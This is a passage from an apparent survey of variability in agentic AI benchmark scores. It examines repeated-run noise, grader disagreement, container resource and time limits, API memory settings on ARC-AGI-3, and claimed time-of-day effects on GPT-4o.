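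Differences in difficulty between tasks have the same effect as correlation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a coding agent that solved 34.4% of its tasks in an average run. If all tasks were equally hard, it would solve a given task in all five of five runs only 0.5% of the time. It did so for 15.5% of the tasks, because some were easy. Applying the formula to each task separately and then averaging the results accounts for these differences.

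Checkers can also lift a chain above $p^n$. Anchan and Sen consider a checker that catches a share $q$ of errors and triggers one retry. If the retry is as reliable as the first attempt, the failure rate per step falls from $\varepsilon$ to

$$\varepsilon(1-q) + q\varepsilon^2$$

If each step in a six-step chain fails 5% of the time, the whole chain passes 73.5% of the time. Adding a checker that catches 60% of errors at each step raises this to 87.8%, or to 82.8% if the checker also spoils 1% of correct answers. The benefit is smaller still if the checker tends to miss the same errors that the worker makes, which is likely when both use the same model.

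Later steps can also repair errors. Wang and colleagues model an agent that makes an error in 3% of steps. Without recovery, only about 5% of runs are free of errors after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, that rises to about 60%. Real agents may be less likely to repair errors. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents rarely acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't measure how often agents recover.

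### Why they sometimes do worse

The formula overestimates the chance of success if $p$ comes from short, separate tests and the model becomes less reliable as its context fills up. Sinha and colleagues separated this effect from the influence of earlier mistakes by editing the history given to each model. Even with an error-free history, some models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, although the largest ones hardly declined. Adding mistakes to the history made models without a thinking phase less accurate but did not affect Qwen3's thinking models.

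Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found a similar dependence in tool use. After an agent called a tool that successful runs of the task rarely used, it was 22.7 percentage points more likely to call another such tool next.

In a strict chain, the first mistake fails the run, so any further errors it causes do not lower the pass rate. They do lower it in pipelines that could otherwise have recovered. These errors also make an evaluator who calculates $p$ from every step of long runs, including steps after a mistake, underestimate how reliable the model is before its first mistake.

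Anchan and Sen show how much the choice of $p$ matters. They had a small open-weight model update an account balance through a series of transactions. The failure rate per transaction, excluding fees because their correct amount depends on the earlier balance, rose from 2.1% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 68% with more than 36,000. If the early rate had held throughout, 38% of runs with 50 transactions would have succeeded, but only 6% did.

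The product formula predicted 1% when it instead used the failure rate for the context length at each step. In another test, a fresh agent took over every five transactions, working from a short note. The predicted success rate for 50 transactions, allowing for information lost in the notes, was 27%, and the observed rate was 24%.

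## Repeated runs of the same pipeline under fixed conditions

The formulas above show how much a score could vary. Several groups measured the actual variation by running the same pipeline repeatedly without deliberately changing anything.

### How far a benchmark score moves

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from software projects. An agent has to fix each problem by editing the code, and automated tests rather than a model decide whether it succeeded. The researchers combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperatures, and put each of the 12 combinations through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

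They served Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, on their own GPUs. They accessed Devstral-2, a larger coding model, through the API of its developer, Mistral. Of the two harnesses, nano-agent is minimal and allows 500 tool calls per run, while R2E-Gym has more features but allows only 100. The table gives the average pass rate and standard deviation across ten repetitions, in percentage points.

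| Model and harness | Usual temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

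The best and worst of ten repetitions were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination. These ranges overstate the typical difference between two repetitions, because the gap between the extremes grows with the number of repetitions. For ten draws from a normal distribution, it averages about three standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median here, two repetitions would differ by 1.7 points on average, so a change to an agent that has no effect can still look like a two-point improvement.

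Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in scores between runs. None of the six standard deviations was lower than at the usual temperature, and three were above 1.5 points. For DeepSWE-preview, temperature zero also lowered the pass rate by 11 to 15 points.

Independent chance on each task could explain all of this variation. If task $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, and the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the score over $N$ tasks is

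$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Tasks that always pass or always fail add nothing to the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma$. Bjarnason and colleagues publish enough detail to estimate $\sigma$ roughly for two combinations of model and scaffold. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solves 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for probabilities), $\sigma$ should be 1.3 to 1.4 points, and the researchers observed 1.5. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solves 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. Under the same assumption, $\sigma$ should be 1.1 to 1.2 points, and they observed 1.1.

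The scores therefore show no sign of a shift across all tasks in a repetition, even for the model behind Mistral's API. But ten repetitions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a shared shift of about a point could go undetected. If the repetitions ran close together, the scores also would not reflect any change from one day to the next.

Scores vary less when there are more questions and each needs less work. In *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, a pipeline based on the hosted model GPT-4o mini answered 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero. The best and worst scores differed by 0.84 points, or 13 questions.

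### Where two runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two runs of the same task first differ. In nano-agent at the usual temperature, the median first difference was at the fifth token for DeepSWE-preview and the ninth for Qwen3-32B. At temperature zero, it was at the 56th and 32nd tokens, respectively. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

At temperature zero, such early differences probably come from the numerical effects of batching on the inference server. Sampling is off, and the models are usually still reasoning about the task at that point, so no tool has returned anything yet. The runs diverged much sooner than the chat answers that Gond and colleagues compared, which typically agreed for hundreds of tokens. The reason for this is unclear.

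In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how the Paginator class works in Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning before one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

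Bjarnason and colleagues see this as a small difference growing into opposite outcomes. That is plausible, but each run involved many more choices after token 94, any of which could have decided the result. Restarting many runs from that point with each of the two wordings and comparing their pass rates would properly test the explanation.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared tool calls instead of tokens. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1.0, with simulated tools that always gave the same response to the same input. When runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps 60% of the time. However, even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps at which runs could diverge.

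Yagubyan found that when a model used nearly the same sequence of tools every time, it succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more. Differences in the tool inputs, such as the wording of a search, had no clear connection with success. A varying sequence doesn't necessarily cause failure, though, since a confusing task could produce both.

### Tracing different answers to a step

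Gupta and colleagues looked for the step at which two runs with different answers first diverged. Their Adobe system decides what to search for, how many searches to start in parallel and when to stop. They asked it 739 questions about product documentation, ten times each, with the same model, tools, documents and sampling settings.

A run counted as a hit if it retrieved the page known to answer the question. The average hit rate was 61.5%. The system found the page in all ten runs for 50.9% of the questions, in only some runs for 18.5%, and in none for 30.6%.

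The system's inconsistency on nearly one question in five would barely affect its total score. If the questions vary independently, the hit rate over all 739 questions has a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points across repetitions.

To trace the differences, the researchers compared all 45 pairs of runs for each question. A model judged the two answers not equivalent in 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total. For each of these pairs, the researchers lined up the recorded steps and looked for the first one where the runs acted differently. They compared tool names and numbers of searches exactly, and compared the text of searches and reasoning by word overlap, with a fixed cutoff.

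| First difference between the two runs | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Number of parallel searches in the first round | 20.1% |
| Other differences in the searches | 23.9% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Only the final answer | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

Differences in searches account for about 44% of the pairs, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that planning the retrieval causes more inconsistency than writing the answer. The method favors that result because one extra search always counts as a difference, while a change of wording counts only if it passes the cutoff. The retrieval category also includes 823 pairs whose searches differed slightly throughout but never clearly diverged at any one step. Excluding those pairs lowers the category's share to 34%.

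A more serious problem is that the researchers set aside the pairs with equivalent answers. If those pairs also started different numbers of searches about as often, the number of searches explains little of the difference in answers. Comparing the hit rates of runs that started three searches and runs that started four, on the same questions, would measure the effect of the plan. Gupta and colleagues do not report this comparison and have not yet tested whether fixing the number of searches makes the answers more consistent.

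Runs with the same searches sometimes contradicted each other, so planning doesn't explain all of the variation. When asked what a development sandbox is, the system wrote in one run that production sandboxes "cannot be reset" and in another that they can be, with caution. The researchers found 185 such contradictions among pairs of runs that differed only in the final answer.

### Does splitting a request make the results less stable?

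Gupta and colleagues compared the agentic system with a simpler one that searches once and then writes its answer. The two found the right page almost equally often, in 61.5% and 61.8% of runs. In 89.8% of the runs where the agentic system found the page, it kept searching afterward, so the extra searching seldom seemed necessary.

The answers differed more than the hit rates. The agentic system's answers were far more complete (97.0% against 74.4%), but the retrieved documents supported fewer of their claims (82.9% against 95.7%), and slightly fewer of the claims were correct (80.9% against 82.8%). GPT-4o assigned these scores, and the researchers did not check them against human judgments.

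The comparison doesn't show which system is more stable, because the researchers report no run-to-run variation for the simpler one. That system always searches once, so its number of searches can't vary and its retrieval may well be steadier, but an average hit rate doesn't measure that. The study is the most direct evidence available here on splitting requests, and it supports the narrower claim that a planner divides the same request differently from run to run, and that this is often the first visible difference between runs that end in different answers.

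### Hard tasks and inconsistent agents

An agent with a pass rate of 50% might always pass half of the tasks and always fail the rest, or it might pass every task half of the time. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to test how reliable a measurement is, tells the two apart:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

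Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the pass rates of different tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same task. The first agent has an ICC of 1 and the second an ICC of 0.

Mustahsan and colleagues calculated the ICC for several models, mostly with 64 runs per question. On the 26 hardest questions of GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, GPT-4o had a pass rate of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, compared with 44.2% and 0.629 for GPT-5, both with web search. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is more capable and more consistent.

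But the ICC measures the share of the variation that comes from differences between questions, not how much the runs vary. According to the published figures, the variance between runs of the same question is about 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5. If each model answered the 26 questions once, GPT-4o's score would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points and GPT-5's about 6. GPT-4o's ICC is low mainly because it failed almost every question, so its results differed little from one question to another. On FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require several documents, GPT-5 had both a lower ICC and a higher variance between runs than GPT-4o.

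In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three current models repeatedly analyzed the same simulated financial data. Differences between runs on the same data accounted for 26% to 46% of the variance of a single decision, equivalent to an ICC of 0.54 to 0.74. These figures are based on only 20 data samples per condition.

Separating the two variances also helps an evaluator decide how to spend a fixed budget. With $n$ tasks and $T$ runs of each, the variance of the average is

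$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

For a fixed total number of runs, the first term shrinks as $n$ grows and the second stays the same, so using more tasks is better than running each task more times. If $\sigma_b^2$ is five times $\sigma_w^2$, then 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

This advice suits evaluators who want to know how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. When Monday's score is compared with Thursday's on the same tasks, the tasks' difficulty cancels out and only the variation between runs matters. For GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions, the 95% interval for accuracy on similar questions is wide, from 28% to 60%, because the set has only 26 questions. The average score on those same 26 questions over 64 runs has a standard error of less than one point, assuming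 the runs are independent.

### Variation from the grader

When a model grades the runs, the agent's measured inconsistency includes the grader's. Mustahsan and colleagues used o4-mini as a grader and expected it to add little variation, but did not measure this. In the regrading test in *MM-ToolSandBox*, the grader alone varied about as much as the whole system. That test had only three repetitions, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

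Replacing the grader had a much larger effect. Three graders from different model families applied the same instructions to the same transcripts, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8%, 53.5% or 58.5% depending on the grader. The strictest grader, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 34 of 100 sampled transcripts, while a majority vote of three human experts passed 44. The Qwen grader also favored Qwen models, scoring them an average of 6.8 points higher than the Gemini grader did, compared with only 1.3 points higher for other models.

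The ranking of the agents hardly depended on the grader. But one agent's pass rate could move by several points over time because a provider had updated the model behind the grader's name. Regrading a set of old transcripts would reveal this.

### Removing agents that cannot affect the score

Developers often test what an agent contributes to a pipeline by removing the agent and rerunning the evaluation. *CausalOdyssey* (Xueer Chen, 2026) did this with a pipeline that suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. One agent ranks the candidate diseases. Three others check the top candidate, propose a follow-up test and write a summary, but none of them can change the ranking. Removing any of these three should therefore leave the ranking's accuracy unchanged.

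In six such reruns with 624 patients, the share of patients whose correct diagnosis was ranked first changed by between −1.8 and +2.4 percentage points. The results changed because each rerun called the ranking agent again, at a temperature of 0.3. The largest change followed the removal of the agent that writes the summary, so a developer could easily have concluded that the summaries were harming the diagnoses.

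In the rerun without the checking agent, the result changed for 57 patients, getting worse for 34 and better for 23. The ranking agent had given different scores in all 57 cases. If each change was equally likely to be for better or worse, the typical net effect would be seven or eight patients, or 1.2 points, and a change of 2.4 points in one of six reruns would not be surprising.

The model ran on a single local GPU, so no provider could have changed it between reruns. A hosted pipeline's score on a test of this size could therefore also change by two points without any change by the provider.

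### How many runs are enough

To detect a difference of $\Delta$ between two systems, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of repetitions for each system as

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between repetitions. The two $z$ values set the risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference. With the usual choices (5% and 20%), they add up to 2.8. At $\sigma = 1.5$ points, an evaluator needs nine repetitions to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. At the smallest and largest standard deviations in their experiment, a one-point difference takes 8 and 51 repetitions.

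A single task can require even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same combination than average results varied between combinations. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

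| Study | What the evaluator wants to know | Conclusion about the number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Which system has the higher pass rate on 500 tasks? | 9 repetitions for a two-point difference, 36 for one point |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | Which of two agents does better on one task? | 39 to 113 runs of each, for the widest gaps on two models |
| Gupta and colleagues | Which questions succeed always, sometimes or never? | Ten runs per question, but too few for rare failures |
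| Mustahsan and colleagues | What is the ICC? | 8 to 16 runs per question, or at least 32 for hard ones |
| *MM-ToolSandBox* | Is the noise smaller than the gaps between groups of models? | Three repetitions, with no general recommendation |
| Chen | Does a component contribute anything? | No number; report how much the unchanged pipeline varies |

The recommendation for the ICC results partly from how Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the ICC. Their estimates fall as the number of runs grows, from 0.686 with two runs per question to 0.629 with 64 for GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions. They estimate $\sigma_b^2$ from the average score on each question without subtracting the noise remaining in those averages, $\sigma_w^2/T$. That omission alone would produce an ICC of 0.685 with two runs. Subtracting the noise would remove most of the drift, but estimates from few runs would still be imprecise.

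### When the runs took place

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that the runs are independent, which may not hold if the runs took place on the same occasion. Bjarnason and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues do not report when their runs took place, and Mustahsan and colleagues give only the month, October 2025. The data from all three papers therefore can't separate the effects of random sampling from numerical effects or changes at a provider. Gupta and colleagues attribute the variation in their system mainly to sampling, but acknowledge that the servers may have contributed.

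Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka do date their runs, most of which they made from September 15 to 17, 2026, using open-weight models on hosted services. They warn that the providers could have changed the software, load or routing at any time. In 156 runs with GLM-5.3, the first and second halves had the same average score to four decimal places. But each half had only about 72 usable runs, so a shift smaller than a third of the standard deviation of a single run could have gone undetected. A difference between busy and quiet hours could also have averaged out within each half.

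## Experiments that change machine resources, time limits and API settings

Several groups kept the model the same and changed the memory available to the agent, the time limit, or the API settings that determine what information is kept between calls. These experiments measure the effect of changing the conditions, whereas repeated runs under fixed conditions measure only how much a pipeline's score varies. The effects range from less than two percentage points to more than 80.

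### Memory and processor limits

An agent in a coding benchmark usually works in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files and a set share of a machine's memory and processors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

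The difference came from how the cluster enforced its limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has separate settings for the amount it guarantees and the maximum above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The service that runs the leaderboard's containers allows such spikes.

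Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six configurations, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows the three configurations for which Anthropic gives error rates. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the resources had no effect.

| Resources per task | Infrastructure errors | Pass rate compared with strict enforcement |
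|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about +2 points (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Anthropic concludes that, up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevent spurious crashes, and that above that level they also start to help the agent solve tasks. Up to that level, errors fell by 3.7 points but the pass rate hardly rose, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above it, the pass rate rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, so prevented crashes can explain less than half of the gain.

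One task, for example, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the standard Python data science packages. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory, so the limit partly determines which model looks better.

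The overall effect is more certain than the turning point. A two-point gain with a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of more than two points, so the true effect at three times the recommended amount could be between a small loss and a gain of more than six points. The evidence for a turning point near that level comes mainly from the crash figures and from individual tasks like this one.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and giving the agent five times the usual memory raised its score by 1.54 points. On Terminal-Bench, the effect was in the same direction for other Claude models, but its size varied.

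An evaluator's own machines can make scores vary from one occasion to the next. Anthropic lists cluster health, the number of tasks running at once and network bandwidth as possible influences, and all of these can change from day to day. It advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard differences below three points unless they know the configurations matched.

Software inside the container can matter as much as memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, repaired the Terminal-Bench 2.0 containers so that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would run properly in them. One repair added a program whose absence had crashed the agent. According to Z.ai, the repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

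Containers can also break after a benchmark's release. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had become faulty because outside resources, such as packages or websites, had changed. Such a fault affects every later run and can raise or lower the score. In one task, a broken build left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong ones. After the repair, the pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

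### How a slow API can lower a score

Anthropic also reports that its staff have "observed anecdotally" that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day. It thinks the likely cause is latency (the time the API takes to respond), which varies with traffic and incidents. Anthropic runs both the evaluations and the servers, so its observation is informed, but it says it has not formally quantified the effect and gives no figures to show how large it is or which hours are worse. The next section covers published measurements by hour and weekday, including a time series for GPT-4o.

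As the earlier example of a 75-second limit showed, slow calls can lower a score without making any answer worse. An agent that works step by step gets fewer steps before its limit. Suppose that the limit is $L$ seconds, and that each step takes $a$ seconds of waiting for the model and $b$ seconds of running tools. The number of steps it can take is about

$$n = \frac{L}{a+b}$$

If each step takes 10 seconds for the model and 5 for the tools, an agent with a 15-minute limit can take 60 steps. If heavy traffic increases the model's time to 15 seconds per step, the agent can take only 45. A task that needs 50 steps then fails, although the model would have solved it with more time.

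The size of a time limit's effect depends on how many runs finish close to the limit. *JevSpawn* (2026) tested an agent on puzzle games with and without a 300-second limit, and scored any game that timed out as zero. On the number game 2048, with up to 108 rounds of play, the average score was 1,102 without the limit and 125 with it, because 85% of games timed out.

The running times without a limit show how easily a slowdown could cause timeouts. In the game 2048, 9% of games took more than 600 seconds and 92% took more than 300, so a 600-second limit would stop 9% of games at normal speed and 92% if every game took twice as long. The longest game took 623 seconds, so a 630-second limit would have stopped none, but it would have stopped 9% if every game had taken just 5% longer.

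A slowdown can also change which model scores higher. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks in finance, the slowest tenth of runs on questions about financial obligations took at least 66 seconds for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at least 108 seconds for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. A 60-second limit would stop some runs of both models, but probably more of Opus's. On questions about companies' performance, the three models tested took 91 to 109 seconds on average, and the 60-second limit lowered their scores steeply.

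Limiting tokens instead of time would remove most of the influence of server speed, but the two limits can favor different systems. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on competition mathematics problems, both on its own and in a harness called OpenCode. The model produced 24.6% fewer output tokens in the harness but took 49.6% longer, because the time includes serving the model, running tools and scheduling the work. A tight token limit would therefore have favored the harness, while a tight time limit would have favored the model on its own.

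### Time limits in Terminal-Bench

In September 2025, Terminal-Bench's maintainers withdrew a top-scoring entry from OpenBlock Labs because the company had given its agent 30 minutes for every task. Most tasks had a five-minute limit, and the agent had extra time on 75 of the 80. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), published by Terminal-Bench, compares this to giving one student longer to finish an exam. The company resubmitted its results with the correct limits and regained first place, so the extra time had not decided the ranking.

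Buchanan and colleagues measured how much time limits affect results on Terminal-Bench 2.1. More than half of all failed runs ended in a timeout, and the share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. Some of these runs would have failed even with more time, so the researchers gave several agents up to 32 times the normal limit to see how many would pass.

With the normal time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. With the longest limit, the gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's advantage therefore came from its speed. The experiment did not change the speed of the API, but a slow API uses up an agent's time just as a slow harness does. Both models ran at a very high reasoning effort, which probably made them unusually sensitive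 to the time limit.

Smaller open-weight models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved many more tasks as the time limit grew, but then leveled off well short of solving them all. In Terminal-Bench, a run that times out can still pass, because the grader tests whatever the agent has left in the container, and 11.8% of the runs that timed out did pass. A time limit lowers scores more in a benchmark that gives every timeout a zero, as *JevSpawn* did.

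How evaluators treat infrastructure failures can affect results even more than the time limit. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of runs from their failure analysis because of problems such as provider interruptions, sandbox crashes and setup timeouts. If an evaluator excluded 27% of runs and 60% of the rest passed, counting the excluded runs as failures would lower the pass rate from 60% to 44%. Excluding them gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but it hides outages that users would experience. It can also inflate the pass rate if interruptions mostly affect long tasks, as daily quotas did in the study by Khanal and colleagues.

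In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) instead counted every failure, whatever its cause. They ran 13 proprietary models through Terminal-Bench 2 five times each with the official limits and five times without limits on memory or the agent's time. Removing the limits raised pass rates by roughly 5–10%. They removed both limits at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra time.

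Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised some limits so that a known correct solution had at least 1.5 times the resources it needed. This protects against a slow machine but not a slow API, because the known solution runs without calling a model, whereas an agent spends much of its time waiting for a model to respond.

Version 4.0, released in August 2026, went much further by raising the processor and memory limits and giving the agent eight hours for every task. Its developers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than they needed and then choosing limits that did not affect the final scores. Justin Bauer, who reviewed tasks for the benchmark, explains in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that agents had failed some tasks because the limits were too low for the work, not because they lacked the ability. The team noticed this only when it looked at results across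 the whole benchmark.

According to its announcement, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and the most capable models now rarely or never time out. Most of the remaining errors occur because a model refuses a task or exceeds the maximum output length. The announcement does not give the number of timeouts for either version. The developers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, so the new limits may not explain all of the improvement.

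An eight-hour limit makes the score much less sensitive to API speed. An agent that normally finishes in one hour would time out only if it ran eight times slower. The exception is Claude Sonnet 5, which still sometimes reached the limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and its running time varied widely. Its score is probably still the most sensitive to a slow API.

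The long limit also changes what the benchmark measures, because an agent that takes seven hours now gets the same credit as one that takes ten minutes. Terminal-Bench requires evaluators to rerun their agents whenever a new version changes the resources, since the old and new scores are not comparable.

### What the model remembers between calls

API settings can have a much larger effect than memory or time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) details how GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. The score measures how efficiently the model plays compared with people, rather than its pass rate.

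Each action in a game requires a new call to the model. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The next call included the model's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions that had led to them, so the model had to work out the game again. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the model's early moves.

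OpenAI changed two API settings. With the first, retained reasoning, each request includes the ID of the previous response, and the API makes the earlier reasoning available to the model again. The second, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. With both changes, the model scored almost three times as high and produced a sixth as many output tokens, although its weights stayed the same.

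OpenAI first retained the model's reasoning, and the model then spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Adding compaction raised the score further, but OpenAI reports a score only for the two changes together. They raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model's official score was 7.8%, but 13.3% is the right starting point because OpenAI measured it on the same public set of games as the 38.3%.

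ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, later found a larger effect with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, in which the model chooses which notes to carry forward, with a "provider adapter" that retains reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the scores on ARC Prize's unpublished games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
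|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effect of reasoning effort depends almost entirely on the harness. In the standard harness, raising it from low to maximum adds 45 points. With the provider adapter, it makes almost no difference, partly because scores are already close to 100%. If a provider changed the default effort, as some have done, one evaluator could see a large drop in scores while another, using the same model and games with a different harness, saw almost none.

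Individual figures are less certain than this overall pattern because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Chance may partly explain why the model did worse at low effort than with none. ARC Prize also omits an effort level if API timeouts and failed retries prevent a reliable run, which happens more often at higher levels.

A slow API also affects one harness more than the other. Across all its tests of GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize found that runs with the provider adapter were about 3.7 times as fast. In a benchmark with a time limit, better memory between calls could therefore raise the score in two ways, by helping the model solve the task and by leaving it more time.

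### Whether these settings are part of the system under test

OpenAI argues that evaluations should include these settings because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. A test that discards the model's reasoning measures a system that few OpenAI customers would choose. The settings are also general API features that were not built for the benchmark.

ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that all models should face the same minimal interface. Otherwise, a higher score might reflect a provider's software for managing long conversations rather than a better model. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games without such help.

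François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every API user. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considers it acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost. The minimal interface may not have been neutral either, as The Decoder notes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of API that lacked features already available for Claude. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them separately.

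An evaluator who wants to know whether a pipeline will work for its users should test it with the settings those users will get. For comparing models, a common interface might be better, or each model could be tested both ways, as ARC Prize does.

Either choice works for comparing the same pipeline on different dates if the settings stay the same. That is easier to ensure when the evaluator's own harness stores the history and decides what to drop. With retained reasoning and compaction, the provider does part of this work, and the evaluator can't read the reasoning that the API carries forward. If the provider changed how it summarizes long histories, the score could change even if the evaluator's code, the settings and the model name stayed the same.

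## Measurements by hour and weekday

Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, but the company published no figures. Checking this requires asking a hosted model the same thing at regular intervals for weeks, as Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) did with GPT-4o in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They concluded that daily and weekly rhythms account for about 20% of the variation in the model's average score. Their figures don't support that conclusion, because random sampling from an unchanging model would produce almost exactly as much variation.

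### One physics question, 6,930 times

The researchers used OpenAI's API to ask a fixed snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. They always used the same prompt and a temperature of 1, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The 6,930 scores averaged 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260.

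The researchers filled in 90 missing answers and averaged the ten answers from each time, which gave a series of 702 points. The series had no significant trend, and the weekly averages stayed close to the overall mean. Within the week, scores were lowest on Mondays and higher from Wednesday to Saturday. They were generally lower from 21:00 to 03:00 German time, which is 3 to 9 p.m. in New York, and higher from 06:00 to 18:00. At first sight, this daily pattern fits the idea that answers get worse when many Americans are online.

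The best combination of weekday and hour was Wednesday at 09:00, and the worst was Tuesday at 03:00. But the average for each of the 56 combinations is based on only about 124 answers, so its standard error is about 0.023. Even if the model never changed, the best and worst of 56 such averages would typically be about 0.11 apart.

### How Fourier analysis finds a rhythm

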